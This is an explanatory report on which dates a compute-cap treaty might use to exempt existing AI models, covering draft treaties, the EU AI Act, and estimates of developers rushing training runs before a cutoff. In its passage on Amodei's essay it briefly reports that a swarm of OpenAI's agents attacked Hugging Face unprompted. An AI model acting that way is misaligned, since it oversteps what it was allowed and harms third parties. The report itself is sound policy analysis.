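# Announcement-date versus entry-into-force cutoffs for grandfathering AI models

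## What is a grandfathering cutoff, and which dates could it use?

Grandfathering means letting something that existed before a rule continue even though the rule would now forbid it. The word comes from voting law in the American South. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted any man who had the right to vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Almost no Black men in Louisiana had that right by then, so the exemption went to white men. Lawyers have since used the word for exemptions in building codes, fishing licences and pollution permits, usually without a racial purpose. A cutoff date is the date by which a person or thing must have met a stated condition to be exempt. In the Louisiana clause, that date was thirty-one years before the rule itself.

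A treaty that limited the size of AI models would probably need a cutoff date too, because some models already in use would exceed the limit.

### Training compute and the compute cap

Today's AI models consist of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model, a computer gives it a piece of text, checks its prediction of what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction, and repeats the process through trillions of words. This process is arithmetic on decimal numbers. A single operation, such as one multiplication, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

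Engineers estimate the figure for the main training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six, since each weight takes part in about six operations per fragment. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, roughly the practical speed of a good 2023 AI chip, need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the largest models often takes months, so a cutoff date can fall partway through.

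A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of FLOP that may go into training one AI model. It is attractive because inspectors could check compliance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and governments can count these chips and monitor their use. Their draft treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP while keeping current AI in use. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both already exceed that cap. Both are also free to download, and no treaty could recall every copy.

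### The life of a treaty

The announcement date is the day on which a government or group of governments publishes the intended rule and its cutoff. The announcement binds nobody. Months or years of negotiation follow, during which nobody is bound unless the negotiating states agree to a standstill, a promise not to worsen the situation while negotiations continue. The negotiators then adopt the text, which settles the wording, but no state has to carry it out yet.

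Signature is the act by which a state endorses a treaty's text, usually before the treaty binds it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out most of these rules, a state that signs subject to ratification need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve first. Even a state that has ratified need not obey the treaty's main rules until entry into force, the day the treaty becomes legally binding, which is usually after a set number of states have ratified. The treaty then binds only the states that have ratified it. A particular duty can start later, on its own date of application.

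Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in December 1997 and opened it for signature in March 1998. It entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after adoption, and its emission limits applied to the years 2008 to 2012. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, so the limits never bound it. The Paris Agreement took less than eleven months from adoption to entry into force. Nobody could have known either interval on the day of adoption.

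At each of these stages, the treaty binds states. A company that trains AI models comes under the cap only when its state writes the cap into national law, which can happen before or after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the company may train a model of any size that national law allows. The gap is the time between the announcement date and entry into force. It allows front-running, which means doing what a rule will forbid before the rule takes effect, in order to keep the result.

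### When the rule binds, the cutoff date and the qualifying event

A treaty has to specify three things separately, though people who discuss grandfathering often confuse them. The first is when the rule becomes binding. The second is the cutoff date, which can be that same day, earlier, or later. The third is the qualifying event, such as the start of training, its end, or public release, which must have happened by the cutoff date.

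A hypothetical example shows how far apart these dates can be. Suppose a group of governments announces a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March 2027. They sign the treaty on 1 December 2027, all of them ratify it by 1 March 2028, and it enters into force on 1 June 2028, with national laws taking effect the same day. A company starts training a model called Heron on 1 February 2027, a month before the announcement. It finishes on 1 September 2027, having used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the cap, and releases Heron publicly on 1 September 2028.

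| Cutoff date | Start of training qualifies | End of training qualifies | Public release qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (1 March 2027) | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Signature (1 December 2027) | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Ratification (1 March 2028) | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Entry into force (1 June 2028) | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |

The rule binds on the same day in every row. The cutoff date matters for Heron only if the qualifying event is the end of training, in which case Heron fails under the announcement cutoff and is exempt under the later ones. Heron is exempt under every cutoff if starting training is enough, and under none if the treaty requires public release. A negotiator who pushes for an early date but ignores the qualifying event could therefore gain very little.

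The cutoff date matters much more for a model that the company starts after the announcement. Suppose it begins training a second model of the same size, Egret, on 1 April 2027 and finishes on 1 November. Egret is not exempt under any of the three qualifying events if the cutoff is the announcement, but a cutoff at signature exempts it if the qualifying event is either the start or the end of training. A company might train a model like Egret to front-run the cutoff, but it might also have planned the model years before.

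"Not exempt" means that from 1 June 2028 the company may not do anything with Heron that the treaty forbids for models above the cap, which could include selling it, running it, or keeping the weights. The company did not break the law by training Heron, because the training ended nine months before the treaty bound anyone. A treaty with an early cutoff can therefore stop a company from benefiting from past training without punishing it for that training.

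Each qualifying event has a drawback. If Heron's training ran at a steady speed, the company had used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the cap, by the day of the announcement and crossed the cap around 26 March. An exemption for training that had started by the announcement would therefore cover a model that was still under the cap that day, and would let the company do about 87 per cent of the training afterwards. The end of training is hard to pin down, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main run, sometimes for as long as they sell it. Public release is easy to observe, but it leaves out models that a company uses only internally. A treaty could also borrow a binding-contract rule, which would exempt projects that someone was already legally committed to on the cutoff date. A company that had signed contracts for chips and electricity would then qualify before it had trained anything.

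The table also simplifies the dates. States sign and ratify on different days, so a cutoff "at ratification" could give developers a different deadline in each country unless the treaty sets one date for all, perhaps the date of the last ratification needed for entry into force. Developers cannot know in advance when a cutoff at entry into force will fall. A government can set an announcement date by itself, but at that point other states have not agreed to anything.

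### Why the question is live in December 2026

Until recently, limits on AI training mostly concerned researchers and campaigners. That changed on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. It proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the essay's direction.

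Amodei's "pacing" differs from a compute cap. Amodei wrote in the essay that it does not mean halting model training. Amodei also held that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, which is one reason a cap would have to be international. A follow-up published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. It called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

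Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" means, expects governments to try it fairly soon anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a concrete scheme that would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable, perhaps from January 2027. Unlike a compute cap on individual models, this scheme would hardly need grandfathering, because it limits what a company does each month rather than the size of any one model.

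President Trump rejected the calls for regulation almost immediately. On 14 September he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, his third such rebuff in three days according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). Two weeks later six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators, board oversight and a vague mention of future laws.

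Britain has gone furthest towards an international text. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for it: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI does good. The leaders' summit is due in November 2027, but Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and the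 tight timetable as obstacles.

As of 5 December 2026, the essays, the accord and the compact have not set a compute cap or a cutoff date. The essays are proposals by a company's chief executive, the accord is voluntary, and the compact has aims but no agreed text. There is also no announcement date in the strict sense used here, because neither the US nor the UK government has published an intended cap with a cutoff. The compact may never become a treaty. G20 leaders' declarations are political commitments that no legislature ratifies, so a cap that bound states would probably need a separate agreement, signed and ratified after the summit.

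Developers can nevertheless predict roughly when a negotiation will take place. Burnham's statement came almost a year before the summit. By comparison, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described a six-week postponement of Anthropic's own next training run as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

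## Which cutoff dates do existing AI laws and draft treaties use?

Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap compute, and the most detailed of these sets its cutoff at entry into force. The European Union already has a law that treats older AI models differently from newer ones, with cutoffs that fall after the law's entry into force.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty of November 2025 caps new models at 10²⁴ FLOP and limits any single run of post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training after a model's main run, which developers use to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant or teach it new skills.

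The draft sets its grandfathering cutoff in Article II's definition of post-training rather than in a separate article. The definition covers any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force". The ban on large training runs therefore doesn't affect an older model, because its main run is over, but its owner can only modify it within the smaller limit for post-training.

Under the MIRI rules, the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could keep selling it and add up to 10²³ FLOP in any one run, or 0.25% of the original training compute. Egret, which the company started after the announcement, would be treated the same way. Articles II and IV do not add successive runs together, but any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

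Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They do not call for withdrawing these models, because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody can recall the copies. Large modifications seemed easier to stop, because inspectors can monitor the chips.

That second claim is weaker than it looks, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025). Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, 10²³ FLOP takes about 73 days. On arithmetic alone, a small hidden cluster could therefore make a forbidden modification to an old model in that time, though it could hardly train a forbidden new one.

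The practical reason also covers only models with published weights. A company could switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, and inspectors could check that it had. Scher and colleagues instead let these models stay because they want people to keep the benefits of existing services such as ChatGPT. They could accept this because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. They add that if someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. A year later, as Amodei's essay noted, AI had begun to do work towards building superintelligence. The case for letting every older model run freely is therefore weaker now than when they wrote the draft, and it will weaken further if entry into force is years away.

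Under Article IV of the draft treaty, a state that discovers a training run above the limits must report it to the treaty's technical body and halt it, and the run may resume only if that body approves. The clause does not distinguish between runs that began before entry into force and runs that began after. A company that had done 3 × 10²⁵ of a planned 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty entered into force would therefore have no right to finish, though it would still have the partly trained weights, which may already be useful. The draft does not define when an AI counts as "created". If a partly trained model counts, the company may also add 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which is one per cent of the compute left in the planned run; if it does not, the company's right to any further training is unclear.

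A developer might also finish a model after the cutoff and claim it was older, since states would have 120 days from entry into force to register their chips. The suggested timetable in the draft's last appendix would make this difficult. Owners would register clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day. A cluster of 1,000 would have to register by day 10 but would need 11.7 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cluster of 100 would have to register by day 100 but would need 117 days.

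The draft offers much less for the period before entry into force. Its Appendix C sketches six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. In the second stage, the United States and China tell each other in advance about training runs and deployments above agreed sizes. In the third, they negotiate the ban and test ways to verify it, and in the fourth, the agreement takes effect. They do not agree to a standstill on large training runs at any earlier stage, so developers could rush to train large models before the ban takes effect. The advance notices would at least leave a record of who trained what and when, which negotiators would need if they later wanted an earlier cutoff.

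MIRI's researchers also wrote a version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same definition of post-training and the same two limits, but a 15-member council replaces joint American and Chinese control. It has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, so readers can't work out from the text the date on which the exemption depends.

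### Other proposals

A treaty needs no cutoff date if it exempts no existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), would require states to ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. It makes no exception for existing models, so Heron's owner would have to delete Heron. A company that trained a large model during the negotiations could use it only until the treaty took effect.

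This removes most of the reward for front-running, but anyone who had downloaded a large open model would be breaking the law by keeping the file, a situation Scher and colleagues thought impossible to police. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it, and for each later state 30 days after that state ratified it. Two small countries could therefore bring it into force between themselves while the companies that own the largest models carried on elsewhere.

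Miotti also expected governments to lower the cap over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The draft calls for a review at least once a year. MIRI's ban applies to training, so a model trained legally stays legal after the cap falls. Under Miotti's draft, the same model would become illegal to possess unless the states added an exemption when they lowered the cap.

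The lower the cap, the more models need an exemption. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One proposal would ban development outright above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. American measures set higher thresholds, which were not caps. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have started with the same threshold.

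Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The abstract gives no cutoff date and leaves open whether existing models would need an audit. Unlike a flat ban, a scheme of this kind can give older models extra time to pass the audit instead of permanently exempting them or banning them.

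*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, ties its pause to a level of AI ability. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan on 9 July, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, the pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, and states limit growth to one doubling a year with tradable permits for computing power. No model has yet reached that level, so the pause would not in itself require grandfathering today's models.

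The plan does address the feature of older models that Scher and colleagues struggled with. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* advises against publishing the weights of the most advanced models, partly because a secret project could use them to build something more powerful. If developers followed that advice, governments could still withdraw a model later.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets developers train models of any size, but those who supply general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry "systemic risk", and their suppliers must also assess and reduce those risks.

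The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and Article 111(3) uses that date as its cutoff. Suppliers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers had more than a year from publication to the cutoff, which is longer than the largest training runs usually take.

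Whether a model qualifies for extra time depends on when it was placed on the EU market, not when it was trained. A model that finished training in June 2025 and went on sale in mid-August got no extra time. Older models get a two-year delay but no permanent exemption. The delay gives them less of an advantage than its length suggests, because the article on fines for these suppliers did not apply until 2 August 2026, so suppliers of new models did not face fines in the first year either.

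Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a supplier does not have to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn data, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. The guidelines also date a model from the start of its large pre-training run and count later development by the same company as part of the same model, so an updated version of a model from before August 2025 can still count as an old model. If a different company modifies the model, it becomes the supplier of a new one, as a rule of thumb, when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 130 times what the MIRI draft would allow in one run. The comparison is imperfect because crossing the European threshold only brings paperwork and safety duties, while crossing MIRI's is forbidden, but it shows how much a cutoff depends on the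 definition of a new model.

Article 111(2) is more lenient toward "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and biometric identification. If a company put such a system on the market or into service before the cutoff, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply only once someone significantly changes its design. This exemption has no end date for most of these systems, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the cutoff can keep selling more units as long as the design stays the same.

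In 2026 the EU postponed this cutoff, which the Act as adopted had set at 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the exemption now depends on the date those rules apply. The cutoff is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old cutoff.

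A company that releases a hiring system in early 2027 will therefore be exempt, although it would have had to comply under the original text. This happens because the exemption is tied to a date that can be postponed, whether or not legislators intended to favour latecomers. A compute cap with its cutoff at entry into force would have the same weakness, and slow ratification would be enough to exempt more models, even if no legislature voted for a delay.

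The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 was even looser. The high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, subject to a final deadline. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Companies at least know when the exemption closes, unlike developers who face a cutoff at entry into force.

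The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, according to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It did add a short grace period for the duty to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video identifiable by machine. That duty began for suppliers on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission and the Council had wanted to give them until February 2027, and the Parliament until November 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says other transparency duties, such as those on companies whose systems interact directly with people, got no extra time.

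### Did developers hurry to release models before August 2025?

The cutoff of 2 August 2025 is a small natural test of front-running, because a developer could gain up to two years to comply by releasing a model a few days earlier. Several well-known models came out in the weeks before it: xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July, Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 11 July and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 on 28 July. But just after it, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August.

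These six dates do not show that releases bunched before the cutoff. Developers were releasing models every few weeks throughout 2025, so a proper test would count all releases on the EU market in June and July and compare them with the same months in other years and with the months after the cutoff. Even a clear cluster would not show that the cutoff motivated the timing, since companies also release models to answer rivals or because a model is ready. The August releases are also weak evidence that developers were indifferent to the cutoff. OpenAI may have been unable to finish GPT-5 a week sooner, and Opus 4.1 was an update of a model from May, so it may have counted as an old model under the Commission's guidelines.

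OpenAI's most important release of the year missed a two-year grace period by five days. The grace period was probably not very valuable, since a company that close to the cutoff would otherwise be expected to try hard to meet it. A late model could still go on sale, its supplier faced no fines for the first year, and OpenAI had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties. Under a compute cap, a developer that missed the cutoff could lose the model altogether, so the lack of a rush in August 2025 is weak evidence of what developers would do before a cap.

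The table compares the two draft treaties with the AI Act as it stands after the 2026 amendment.

| Text | Cutoff date | Qualifying event | Treatment of older models or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Entry into force | Model "created" (not defined) | Use stays legal; further training up to 10²³ FLOP per run |
| Miotti | None | None | Same ban as for new models, including possession |
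| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Placed on the EU market | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Placed on the market or put into service | Exempt until a significant design change; 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Placed on the market or put into service | Same as for stand-alone systems |
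| AI Act, marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Placed on the market | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, parts of the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Placed on the market or put into service | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

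## Why might a late cutoff set off a rush to train, and how large could it be?

A developer that missed the cutoff of a compute cap could lose its new model altogether, so between the announcement and entry into force it would have to decide whether to train a model sooner, or make it larger, than planned.

### The developer's choice

Front-running pays when

q × e × V > C

Here q is the chance that the cap enters into force while the rushed model is still useful, and e is the chance that the model is exempt if that happens. V is what the developer gains, under a cap, from owning the rushed model instead of the one it would have trained anyway. C is the extra cost of training sooner or training a larger model, minus anything the rushed model would earn if no cap came.

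The cutoff date mainly changes e. If the cutoff is the announcement, e is zero for every run started afterwards, and no value of V makes rushing worthwhile. If the cutoff is entry into force, e is close to one for any model that meets the qualifying event in time. A cutoff at signature or ratification leaves a shorter window than one at entry into force.

Whatever the cutoff, the chance q is low when a single government has published a proposal, and it rises as states sign and ratify. With a late cutoff, e stays high as q rises, so a developer can wait to commit its money until the cap looks likely. With an announcement cutoff, e falls to zero before q has risen much.

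V depends on how long the exempt model stays ahead of new models trained under the cap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, and the exempt model took 10²⁷. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. At that rate, new models would take a little over six years to make up the thousandfold difference, and tripling the exempt model's compute would add one more year. Epoch's range is twofold to sixfold a year, so catching up could take between about four and ten years. V is also higher when few rivals own exempt models, and lower when the treaty restricts what owners may do with them, as the MIRI draft's limit on post-training would.

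The rental cost of chips gives a rough estimate of C. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts it at $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100-class chip. At $2 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, so tripling it adds $2.8 billion. A developer that puts q at 50% and e at 90% would gain from the larger run if V exceeded about $6.2 billion. With q at 10%, V would have to exceed $31 billion. The probabilities are invented, and C leaves out the value of the work the chips would otherwise have done, but the leading companies could afford the extra compute. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

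### When the last run would start

If a developer knew the cutoff date, starting its last large run earlier would add compute in proportion to the extra training time, but would mean using older chips and algorithms. Epoch estimates that chips improve about 1.35-fold a year for the same money. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, this makes training about four times more efficient for each year the developer waits to start. The best length for a run is then 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach this length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

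The ideal start is therefore about nine months before the cutoff, but nobody knows the date of entry into force that far ahead if it depends on ratifications. The Paris Agreement entered into force 30 days after enough states had joined. A developer that waited for certainty under such a clause could not have trained a large model in time. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed 180 days after the 65th ratification, which is enough time for a developer that knows the ban is coming to complete a six-month training run. Treaties include such waiting periods to let states prepare, but a long waiting period combined with a late cutoff would also give developers a window in which q is almost one.

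### How long could the gap last?

Some well-known arms-control and environmental treaties took the following times from signature to entry into force.

| Treaty | Opened for signature, or signed | Entered into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 6 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 15 |
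| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 16 March 1998 | 16 February 2005 | 83 |

The list leaves out treaties that have never taken effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not.

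Gaps of 6, 12, 24 and 36 months are therefore reasonable to test, and if anything too short. They also have to cover the negotiation before signature. Governments agreed in December 2011 to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement, and even its quick ratification came almost five years later. A compute treaty that needed only a few ratifications could move faster, and AI's record in 2026 gives governments reasons to hurry that they lacked in climate talks.

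### Ordinary growth and the extra from a rush

Models would grow between the announcement and entry into force even if no developer knew about the cap. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If that continues, the largest training run after a gap of t months would be 5^(t/12) times as large as at the start.

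The table applies this to a developer whose largest run at the announcement is 10²⁷ FLOP, a round figure. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers have probably trained larger models since without disclosing their size. The third column uses Epoch's 90% range for yearly growth, fourfold to sixfold. The last column assumes that a rush triples the final run.

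| Gap | Ordinary growth | Range | Largest ordinary run (FLOP) | Largest run with a threefold rush (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 2 to 2.4 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 12 months | 5 times | 4 to 6 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 24 months | 25 times | 16 to 36 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 7.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 36 months | 125 times | 64 to 216 | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 3.75 × 10²⁹ |

A cutoff at entry into force exempts everything in the last two columns. With a 24-month gap, it exempts a model 25 times as large as the largest one at the announcement, even if nobody rushes. The rush triples that size, but ordinary growth would do the same in about eight months. A tenfold rush would equal about 17 months of growth. So a delay in ratification can matter as much as front-running, and a late cutoff would not be harmless even if developers never front-ran.

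The 36-month row is the least certain. Runs cannot keep getting longer once they reach nine months, and yearly growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. At that slower rate, compute would grow 13-fold over a 24-month gap and 46-fold over a 36-month gap. The number of available chips also limits growth. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is optimistic for a very large cluster, the ordinary run at 36 months would occupy the equivalent of 13 million H100s for nine months. The largest known data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

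A threefold rush looks more feasible over a short gap, because over a long one ordinary growth in training compute uses up the capacity that a rush would need. The rushed run in the 12-month row needs about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for nine months, slightly more than all of Colossus 2. With a 24-month gap, the run needs 8 million, more than twice what Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold in January 2028.

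### Do developers already train as fast as they can?

If developers already used every chip they could get to train the largest possible models, a cutoff could not make them go faster, and the last column of the table would be wrong. Competition for chips gives this objection some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year and that spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that started building one on the day of the announcement could not use it before a 12-month deadline.

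Training one large model, however, takes only a small part of the chips a developer already has. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final training runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. As shares of FLOP rather than spending, these figures would be somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and the other half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

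OpenAI has also chosen a smaller training run when it could have done a larger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new post-training methods gave better returns than a larger main run, and that OpenAI lacked the time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and calls that "pretty irresponsible". Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixteenth as much. This comparison overstates how large a rush could be, because OpenAI had fewer chips when it trained GPT-4.5, but it suggests that tripling a run is a modest assumption.

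A developer could also rent more compute. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This is much easier for one company than for five at once, because a general rush would raise the price of every chip, and therefore C.

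The main drawback of a rush is that it takes chips away from other uses, including experiments. Developers run experiments before a big training run because a bad recipe can waste it, and Transformer's article reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals despite its enormous training run. A rushed model may therefore be large but mediocre, which lowers V. However, many of today's experiments help prepare the next, larger model, and they are less useful to a developer that expects that model to be banned. As the cap becomes more likely, developers therefore give up less by diverting chips, and q rises at the same time.

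So developers are acquiring chips nearly as fast as they can, but they could make any one training run much larger. A cutoff would mostly change how they divide the chips they have.

### How many models would a late cutoff exempt?

A treaty would also exempt models from runs smaller than the largest. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various compute thresholds. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median total by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

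| End of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

If a government announces a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 and the treaty enters into force two years later, an entry-into-force cutoff would exempt 88 more models than an announcement cutoff, on the median figures. For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would exempt 57 more, more than tripling the total. Both figures count models that would be trained without a rush. A rush might not add many to the count, because it could enlarge models that would have exceeded the cap anyway. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, and those are the most likely to be enlarged.

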